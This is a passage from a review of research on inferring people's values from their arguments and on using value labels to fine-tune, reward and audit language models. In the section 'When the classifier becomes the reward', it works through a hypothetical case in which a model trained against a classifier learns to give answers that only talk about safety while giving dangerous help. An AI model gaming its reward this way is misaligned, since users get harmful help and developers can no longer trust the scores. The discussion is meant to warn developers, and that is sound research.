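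The researchers ran 100 tests, one for each combination of five political forums, four measures of similarity and five minimum amounts of data per user. For each test they calculated a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data if disagreeing pairs have less similar profiles, divided by the probability of the data if there is no difference. A value above 3 counts as evidence of lower similarity, and one below 1/3 as evidence against it. Most tests favoured no difference. Six came out above 3, and five of those were from the Black Lives Matter forum, where profiles varied most. Those five reuse much of the same data, so they are closer to one positive finding than to five.

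People can share values and disagree about facts, so even perfect profiles might predict disagreement badly. But there are also signs that the profiles were poor. "Stimulation", the value of novelty and excitement, was one of the two most frequent values among the users of all five forums. People arguing about Brexit and climate policy seem unlikely to appeal to excitement so often. The profiles also ignore whether a user is for or against a value, a practice that Borenstein and colleagues criticise. Two people who argue about tradition from opposite sides could therefore have similar profiles.

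Van der Meer and colleagues collected self-reports from 26 recruited participants rather than from the Reddit users whose values they had estimated. Each participant filled in a 21-item Schwartz questionnaire and said whether they agreed with each of 22 Reddit posts. The researchers then compared each participant's questionnaire with the estimated profile of the post's author. Most of these tests were inconclusive, which is unsurprising with so few participants. Nobody compared a Reddit user's estimated profile with that user's own answers, and the researchers say that users should verify such profiles themselves.

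### Choices and the reasons people give for them

In a 2020 consultation in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six options for energy policy, and 876 of them explained at least one of their choices in writing. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) used these data in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* to estimate how each person ranked five values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

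Their simplest method uses only the choices. It uses a table of which values are relevant to which option, and scores each value by adding up the points given to the options it is relevant to. Suppose a resident gives 60 points to letting inhabitants organise energy themselves and 40 to leaving it to the market. In the table, all five values are relevant to the first option, but only cost-effectiveness, leadership and cooperation are relevant to the second. Those three values get 100 points each, while nature and self-determination get 60 each.

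Now suppose that the resident's only comment, on the first option, is that people should decide for themselves. This conflicts with the ranking, which puts self-determination last. Liscio and colleagues give priority to the comment, following the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that to value something is partly to treat it as a reason when deliberating. Their method assumes that the three higher-ranked values did not motivate this choice and removes their links to the first option, which lowers them to 40 points. Self-determination and nature are now tied at 60, and a tie-breaking rule puts self-determination first because the resident mentioned it. Nature comes second, although the resident never mentioned it, because it was not originally ranked above self-determination.

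To evaluate the methods, two people who knew the consultation read participants' choices and comments and judged which of two values mattered more to each participant. They agreed on only 45% of the 269 comparisons they both judged. Where they agreed, the combined method matched their answer 2.64 times as often as the choices-only method did, but using the comments alone worked almost as well. The evaluators had read those comments too, which gave methods that used them an advantage. The participants never said whether any ranking was right.

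The choices-only method was also a weak baseline. In the starting table, cost-effectiveness is relevant to all six options, so the method ranked it first or joint first for everyone, whatever they chose. A better table might have made choices look more informative.

Liscio and colleagues also propose following up with people whose choices and comments point to different rankings. The system would start with the participants whose two rankings differ most and ask whether it had interpreted their comments correctly. If it had, the person could reconsider the choice or explain it further.

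So far the researchers have only simulated this, by looking up the label annotators had already given a comment instead of asking a participant. Selecting participants by conflict worked no better than selecting them at random. It tended to pick people who had written very little, because having few comments creates many ties in one ranking, which makes it look inconsistent with the other. The simulation also left out the possibility that real participants might have corrected mistakes the annotators shared, or changed their minds.

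### Whether people know their own reasons

Asking people again only helps if they can say why they made a choice. Nisbett and Wilson questioned whether people can in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

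Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour as an outside observer would, by finding a cause that sounds plausible. This makes it hard to check value labels by asking an argument's author, because the annotators also chose plausible justifications, and both could agree on a value that played no part in the author's decision. However, the shoppers Nisbett and Wilson studied were choosing between identical stockings, so they had no good reason to give. Someone who has thought about abortion or immigration for years may know their reasons much better.

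Experiments on moral dumbfounding use moral judgements instead. Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy described them in an unpublished manuscript in 2000. In one story, a brother and sister have sex once, use contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Many participants said this was wrong and kept saying so after the interviewer had answered each of their reasons. Some admitted that they couldn't explain why. This suggests that they made the judgement first and found reasons for it afterwards.

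Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) disputed this in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, finding that many participants didn't believe the story's assurance that nobody would be harmed. For those people, possible harm remained a sincere reason that the interviewer had not really answered. Dumbfounding is also less relevant to ordinary arguments, because the stories were designed to remove the usual reasons, while most policy disputes involve plenty of them.

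In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in Sweden to rate their agreement with a series of moral statements on paper. A hidden strip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements while leaving the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor e-mail and internet traffic might now appear to have agreed that it should be permitted. When the researchers asked participants to explain their answers, 69% failed to notice at least one of the two reversals. Many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had marked.

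A participant who defended monitoring might have said that it prevents terrorism. A classifier would correctly label this as an appeal to societal security, but the participant had sided against monitoring a few minutes earlier. The appeal may still have been sincere, because most people care about both safety and privacy. The experiment gives more reason to doubt inferences about how people rank values than inferences about which values they hold.

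The experiment also casts doubt on treating questionnaire responses as the correct record of people's values, since participants accepted altered survey responses as their own. But the experimenters had given participants false evidence of what they believed. A typical online commenter is given no such evidence, so the 69% is not an estimate of how often people argue for views they don't hold.

### Which values people use to persuade opponents

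If people argued from whatever values would appeal to their audience, their arguments would be poor evidence of their own values. In *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), Feinberg and Willer asked American liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives, and conservatives to write an argument for making English the official language that would persuade liberals. Only 9% of the liberals appealed to values more typical of conservatives, such as loyalty, and only 8% of the conservatives appealed to values more typical of liberals, such as fairness.

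Yet in further experiments, arguments that fitted the audience's values were more persuasive than arguments based on the other side's values. Most writers seem not to have made such arguments, perhaps because the reasons that convince them come to mind first.

Feinberg and Willer's experiments support using arguments as evidence about the people who wrote them, at least for telling political camps apart. A classifier that found many appeals to fairness in an argument for same-sex marriage would be detecting a value typical of the writer's camp, even if the writer was addressing opponents. But the experiments compared arguments with the values typical of each camp, and two liberals can rank fairness and care differently. All participants also argued for a position that their own camp usually supports, so the experiments don't cover crowdworkers who have to argue both sides. Nor do they cover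 professional speechwriters, who are probably better at adapting to an audience.

### Whether reported values predict behaviour

One test of whether people hold the values they state is whether they act on them. Bardi and Schwartz's *Values and Behavior* (2003) compared people's answers to a values questionnaire with how often they did things that express each value, as reported by the people themselves and, in some of the studies, by partners or peers. The relation between a value and the matching behaviour was strong for stimulation and tradition; moderate for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction; and weak for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence.

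Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms explain much of this pattern. Nearly everyone helps friends and obeys basic rules because others expect it, so such behaviour is weak evidence of how much a person values benevolence or conformity. Few people feel pressure to seek excitement, so those who seek it are more likely to value it. Something similar may happen in writing, since Ponizovskiy and colleagues found that references to security and conformity, among other values, did not match people's ratings of those values. The parallel isn't exact, because references to power also failed to match people's ratings even though power was moderately related to behaviour, perhaps because people pursue power more readily than they write about it.

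Boyd and colleagues are more sceptical about questionnaires. They found that questionnaire scores were related to only 6 of the 27 themes in what people wrote about their past week, while the themes from the values essays were related to 14. They conclude that people's own words predict behaviour better. But they measured behaviour with another essay, which the same people wrote in the same survey. Someone who likes to write about family will probably do so in both essays, even if they spend no more time with their family than others do. Many of the 27 themes, such as yard work and car repairs, also have no clear connection with any of Schwartz's values, so we shouldn't expect even a good values questionnaire to predict them.

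These relations are too weak to predict an individual's behaviour from an argument they make. Suppose mentions of a value correlate at 0.3 with how highly people rate it, and this rating correlates at 0.4 with a behaviour. If mentions are related to the behaviour only through the rating, they correlate with it at 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.12.

A direct test would need arguments from people whose values had been measured separately. Researchers could give participants a values questionnaire and, some weeks later, ask them to argue about several policies. Half would choose which side to defend, and the other half would be assigned one at random. Annotators who knew nothing about the writers would then label the arguments. If the labels matched the questionnaire only among those who chose their side, this would show that the match depends on sincerity. Participants could also divide real money between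 causes connected with the policies, so that the questionnaire wouldn't be the only measure of their values. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15, each half would need about 350 people. Detecting a difference between the halves would take considerably more.

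## Using value labels to train, steer and audit models

Value labels could be useful to AI developers even if they reveal little about the people who wrote the arguments. Researchers have tried using them to make a model argue as a traditionalist would, and to find out which values a training dataset encourages. But the labels don't rank the values, so anyone who wants a model to follow particular priorities has to get them from another source.

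### Training a model to imitate a value profile

The most direct attempt used the 2023 argument collection. In *From Values to Opinions*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, to answer questions as people with a given set of priorities would.

The priorities came from the European Social Survey, whose participants also fill in one of Schwartz's questionnaires. Kang and colleagues used the answers of 54,763 people in 28 countries to score each person from 1 to 6 on each of the ten values. They sorted people with similar scores into 100 clusters, then averaged the scores within each cluster and each country to get 128 target profiles. They trained a separate model for each profile.

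The arguments served only as training data, for two tasks. In the first, *argument generation*, the model learns which arguments a person with the target profile would make. For each argument, a program finds the lowest target score among the values in the argument's label. If that score is at least 3, the model learns to write "I would say" followed by the argument. Otherwise, it learns to write "I would not say".

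This rule can have odd results. One profile in the paper scores 4.2 on tradition, 3.4 on stimulation, 3.1 on security and less than 3 on everything else. The argument that many cultures include whaling has labels for tradition and conformity, and conformity scores only 2.9. A model with this profile would therefore learn not to make the argument, even though tradition is its highest value. It would also learn to reject the argument about endangered species, because universalism scores 2.7. The rule assumes that people never make an argument that appeals to a value they rate low, but a real traditionalist would probably defend whaling as a custom.

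In the second exercise, *question answering*, the model reads an argument and states how well one of the argument's values describes the target group, on a six-point scale from "Not like me at all" to "Very much like me". If the group scores 4.2 for tradition, the correct answer is "Somewhat like me" (4) 80% of the time and "Like me" (5) the other 20%. This exercise gives the model the target scores almost directly, so the text of the argument hardly matters.

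### How well the imitation works

Kang and colleagues compared the trained models with untrained models whose prompts included the profile and a definition of each value. The table gives the mean squared error on a scale from 0 to 1, so lower is better.

| Model | Values questionnaire | Everyday behaviour | Opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, profile in the prompt | 0.189 | 0.073 | 0.137 |
| ChatGPT, profile in the prompt | 0.146 | 0.127 | 0.169 |
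| LLaMA, trained on argument generation | 0.182 | 0.137 | 0.174 |
| LLaMA, trained on question answering | 0.053 | 0.075 | 0.099 |
| LLaMA, trained on both | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.099 |

Argument generation alone barely helped on the questionnaire, and on the other two tests it did worse than putting the profile in the prompt. Most of the improvement came from the exercise that reveals the scores. That exercise also has the same answer format as the questionnaire, so the low error on the questionnaire is unsurprising.

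The opinion test is the most informative because it uses real answers. It compares each model's answers to 123 survey questions about trust, well-being, politics and democracy with those of the group the model imitates. Training lowered the error from 0.137 to 0.099, or from a typical miss of 0.37 to 0.31. This improves on prompting, but the error is still large. If a group's average answers all lay between 0.2 and 0.8, answering 0.5 to every question would give an error of at most 0.09.

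In the behaviour test, the model reads 500 short descriptions of everyday actions and says whether it would act the same way, so the test doesn't measure anyone's actual behaviour. There are 50 descriptions for each value, half of which fit the value and half of which go against it. Kang and colleagues then compare how often the model's answers fit the value with the target score. If they rescale the scores linearly to run from 0 to 1, a 4.2 for tradition becomes (4.2 − 1)/5 = 0.64, and the model should give the traditional answer 64% of the time. This assumes that people act on a value in proportion to how highly they rate it, but the relation between values and behaviour is weak for several values, as the previous section described.

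A model can also do well on the test by accident. If it agreed with every description, exactly half of its answers would fit the value. For the traditionalist profile above, such a model's error would be 0.033, less than half of the trained models' average of 0.071. Other profiles may be further from the middle of the scale, so the comparison is inexact. But a low error doesn't show that a model has learned how people with certain values behave. Training on both exercises did significantly better than the prompt for only two of the ten values, achievement and self-direction.

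### Whether training changes actions or only answers

These tests show that fine-tuning can change the answers a model gives about values and opinions. A model could learn to give answers that express care for nature and still carry out a task without taking nature into account. Chetvergov and colleagues mention a benchmark, ValueActionLens, that examines this gap between stated values and actions.

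Researchers could test whether the training affects actions by training two copies of a model on opposite profiles and having each book trips for clients who never mention the environment. If the copy trained to value nature books more trains and fewer flights, the training has affected its actions. If both copies book the same trips but explain them differently, only their explanations have changed. A third copy, trained on the same arguments with shuffled labels, would show how much of any difference comes from additional training alone.

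The test tasks would have to look unlike the training data. A model trained on arguments about climate policy might treat a question about flights as another question about its opinions and give the answer it learned. It is less likely to do so when the choice about flights is a small part of a long task, such as arranging a conference.

### Scoring a model's own answers

*Value FULCRA* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023) labels text written by models rather than people. It uses 2,500 questions, most of which testers wrote to provoke harmful answers, and two answers to each from various open models. Each answer gets a score for each of Schwartz's ten values: +1 if it supports the value, −1 if it goes against it and 0 if there is no clear connection.

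For example, one question is how much hitmen cost. An answer that says hiring one is illegal and offers help to anyone in danger gets +1 for conformity, security and benevolence. An answer that lists prices gets −1 for conformity and security, but +1 for achievement, presumably because it completes the task. The argument corpora have no negative labels, so they couldn't record that the second answer undermines security.

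GPT-4 produced most of the labels. It labelled every answer five times, using a different prompt each time, and the majority vote became the label. Three people with master's degrees in psychology then checked the answers whose labels varied most between prompts.

Yao and colleagues next trained models to predict the scores. The best, based on Llama-2-7B, was right 83.2% of the time, but easy cases raised this average. Its accuracy was about 94% for hedonism and stimulation, which come up so rarely in these conversations that "no connection" is nearly always correct. It was lower for three of the four values that best distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones in the same study: 76.7% for conformity, 71.6% for security and 63.0% for benevolence.

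To steer a model, someone chooses a target score for each value, and training rewards answers whose scores are close to the target. With ordinary geometric distance, the reward for an answer with scores $v_i$ and a target $t_i$ would be

$$\text{reward} = -\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10}(v_i - t_i)^2}.$$

If the target is +1 for conformity, security and benevolence and 0 for everything else, the refusal to give prices has a distance of 0. The answer with the price list differs from the target by 2 each on conformity and security and by 1 each on benevolence and achievement, so its distance is √10, or about 3.2.

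The target again comes from outside the labelled data. Yao and colleagues suggest setting it by asking experts, averaging a country's survey answers or giving each user a questionnaire. Their 2023 preprint describes this kind of training but doesn't report testing it.

### When the classifier becomes the reward

A classifier's errors matter more in training than in an audit. The texts in an audit don't change in response to the classifier, but a model trained to raise the classifier's scores produces more of whatever scores well, including texts that score well by mistake.

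Suppose a model gives three kinds of answers to risky questions. Some protect the user's safety, some only talk about safety while giving dangerous help, and the rest do neither. The classifier accepts 80% of the protective answers, 5% of those that do neither, and 95% of those that only talk about safety, because they are full of safety-related words. In each round of training, the developers keep the accepted answers and retrain the model to give the three kinds in the same proportions as in the accepted set.

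| Rounds of training | Protect safety | Only talk about safety | Neither | Accepted by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2% | 78% | 22% |
| 2 | 86% | 12% | 1% | 81% |
| 10 | 64% | 36% | 0% | 85% |
| 20 | 24% | 76% | 0% | 91% |

Training works very well at first, but then the model gets worse while its score keeps rising. An ordinary test of the classifier would give little warning, because only 2% of the original answers were of the deceptive kind. The developers would have to read a sample of the model's new answers every few rounds to notice the problem.

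The example describes a possible failure, which neither Kang and colleagues nor Yao and colleagues report. How likely it is depends on whether the model can find answers that fool the classifier, and on how long training continues. Developers can reduce the risk by stopping training early, or by adding answers that fool the classifier to its training data as they find them.

Another problem with labels of invoked values is that, even with a perfect classifier, a model can be rewarded for an answer that goes against the value it mentions. If a model writes, "Out of respect for your family's traditions, I have cancelled the wedding," the classifier would correctly label the sentence as an appeal to tradition and the model would get its reward, even if cancelling the wedding goes against those traditions. Scores such as those in Value FULCRA are better for training because they can record that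 an answer opposes the value it mentions. But someone still has to judge correctly what the answer would do, which is much harder for many requests than for one asking for a price list of hitmen.

### Auditing the data that models learn from

Many chat models learn from datasets of human preferences. People see two answers to the same message and choose the better one, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like those they chose. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) examined which values such datasets contain.

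They made their own list of seven groups of values from the literature in philosophy and the study of technology, instead of using Schwartz's values. Five researchers applied the list to 6,501 texts from a dataset Anthropic had published. In a trial with 200 texts, the five reached an alpha of 0.85, far above the 0.41 to 0.49 of the argument collections. Their task was easier, since each text got one of seven labels instead of any number of labels from a list of 54.

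Obi and colleagues then trained RoBERTa on these labels and used it to classify three whole datasets. Its F1 ranged from 0.63 for "Empathy and helpfulness" to 0.88 for "Justice and human and animal rights", although the test set had only about 40 examples of the latter. People checked 500 of its classifications and found 84% correct.

"Wisdom and knowledge" was the most common value in all three datasets, with a share of up to 78%, and justice was the rarest. Obi and colleagues worry that models trained on such data will handle moral questions badly, though they acknowledge that an imbalance needn't harm performance. The imbalance may mainly reflect what people ask chatbots. For example, one text labelled "Wisdom and knowledge" asks which branch of the military has the most personnel.

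A comparison within the Anthropic dataset is more revealing:

| Value | Answers people chose | Answers people rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% |
| Justice and human and animal rights | 1.76% | 1.76% |

Preference training uses the difference between chosen and rejected answers, but the audit finds almost no difference in their value labels. People may still have considered values when choosing, but the classifier could have missed the difference. It labels the whole conversation, including the user's messages, which are the same in both versions. It also accepts only 128 tokens, roughly 100 words, so in a long conversation it may never reach the final reply, where the two versions differ.

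The labels also don't show whether a reply respects the value. When a user asks how to buy a slave and the reply is just "Are you sure you want to do that?", the label is "Justice". In another conversation, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the reply goes along with it. People had chosen this reply over the alternative, and its label is "Civility and tolerance". Obi and colleagues cite the case as a reason to audit datasets, and they are right that it should worry developers. But a person found the problem by reading the text, and a count of labels would have included the reply as an example of civility.

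To audit which values a model would learn from preference data, auditors should label only the final replies, record whether each one supports or opposes a given value, and compare the two replies in each pair. Suppose that in each of 1,000 pairs, exactly one reply protected privacy. If people chose that reply in 700 of the pairs, training on their choices would reward protecting privacy.

A classifier's errors can also create an apparent preference that isn't in the data. When Chetvergov and colleagues tested language models on Russian texts, the models labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism. If the models made no other mistakes, an audit of 100 texts of each kind would count about 127 as benevolence and 73 as universalism, so a balanced dataset would seem to favour kindness to people one knows over fairness to everyone.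 One model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. As with trends over a large corpus, more data wouldn't correct this bias, but a hand-labelled sample could reveal it.

### Values on both sides of a decision

An argument usually gives reasons for one side. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) instead started from situations and listed considerations for and against. When someone tells a lie to protect a friend's feelings, for example, honesty is a reason against the lie and the friend's well-being is a reason for it.

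Their dataset, ValuePrism, covers 31,000 situations that people had submitted to an earlier website for moral questions. GPT-4 generated about 218,000 values, rights and duties for these situations and labelled whether each supports the action, opposes it or could do either. Three annotators checked a tenth of the data, and all three approved 91% of the entries and 87% of the labels. Sorensen and colleagues also asked 613 people from varied backgrounds whether they agreed with a sample of the entries, and found no significant differences between groups, although all 613 lived in the United States.

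Sorensen and colleagues used the data to train a family of models called Kaleido. To judge an action $a$, a Kaleido model adds up the values it has listed:

$$V(a) = \sum_{v} R(v \mid a) \times V(v \mid a),$$

where $R$ is the relevance of a value to the action and $V(v \mid a)$ is how far the value supports or opposes it. With invented numbers, if honesty has a relevance of 0.9 and a support of −0.8, and the friend's well-being has 0.8 and +0.7, the total is −0.72 + 0.56 = −0.16, a slight verdict against the lie.

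This formula uses relevance in place of priority, which is a doubtful substitute. The models learned to score relevance by predicting whether GPT-4 had listed a value for the situation. Their scores correlate at only 0.25 to 0.31 with the share of people who consider the value relevant, and even a perfect relevance score wouldn't show how much people care about the value. Users can remove a value by setting its weight to zero, but then they are supplying the priority themselves.

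The formula predicted people's moral judgements well on some datasets and badly on others. On one, it was right 77.9% of the time, compared with 51.6% for always giving the most common answer. On another, it was right 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.7% for the most common answer, although a simple correction raised its accuracy to 63.0%. It seems more useful for detecting disputes than for settling them. When a model's verdict was uncertain, people were more likely to have marked the situation as ambiguous or controversial.

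### Asking people which values are wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, collected both values and comparisons between them directly from 500 Americans who were representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three difficult questions posed to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and discussed with GPT-4 what a good answer should take into account.

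To get past slogans such as "abortion is murder", GPT-4 asks participants about choices they have made and what they paid attention to when making them. It then lists what they paid attention to on a "values card", which they can edit. One card about honesty includes noticing doubts about one's own claims, while another includes physical feelings of openness or constriction when speaking. Both would probably get the label "be honest" in the argument collections. About 97% of participants ended up with a card.

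GPT-4 then wrote stories about a person who moves from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. If most of them agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" has 85 values and 100 arrows, and each arrow applies to a stated context, such as advising someone in distress. To find the wisest values, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, a method for ranking web pages. A value scores highly if arrows lead to it from other high-scoring values, so it can rank at the top even if few people voted for it directly. In the abortion case, a value from a woman who had considered having an abortion herself reached the top this way.

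The moral graph comes closer to the values people hold than any of the argument labels, because people describe their own choices and approve the description. In a survey afterwards, 89.1% felt that the process had represented them well. But GPT-4 had a large influence on the result, because it wrote the stories so that each change would look like progress. A reader may agree with a persuasive story whichever of the two values it favors. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model can bias the method. They could measure part of this bias by showing some participants the same two values in the opposite order, with an equally persuasive story.

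Here, one value is "wiser" than another if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other, for example because the wiser value balances the other with something else that matters. With a priority in Schwartz's sense, by contrast, the person keeps both values and gives one more weight. In the whaling dispute, a value that reconciled custom with the protection of species would be wiser than either. If participants couldn't find such a value, the graph would contain no recommendation. Klingefjord and colleagues report that they left out about 4% of cases for this reason.

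Klingefjord and colleagues leave training a model on the graph to future work. They show a conversation about a child who refuses his medication, in which GPT-4 looks up the values that fit each stage and bases its answers on them. None of the three original questions was about medication, so the example suggests that the cards can guide a model in a new situation. But one of the researchers played the parent, and a single conversation can't show whether other parents would find the advice better than GPT-4's usual answers.
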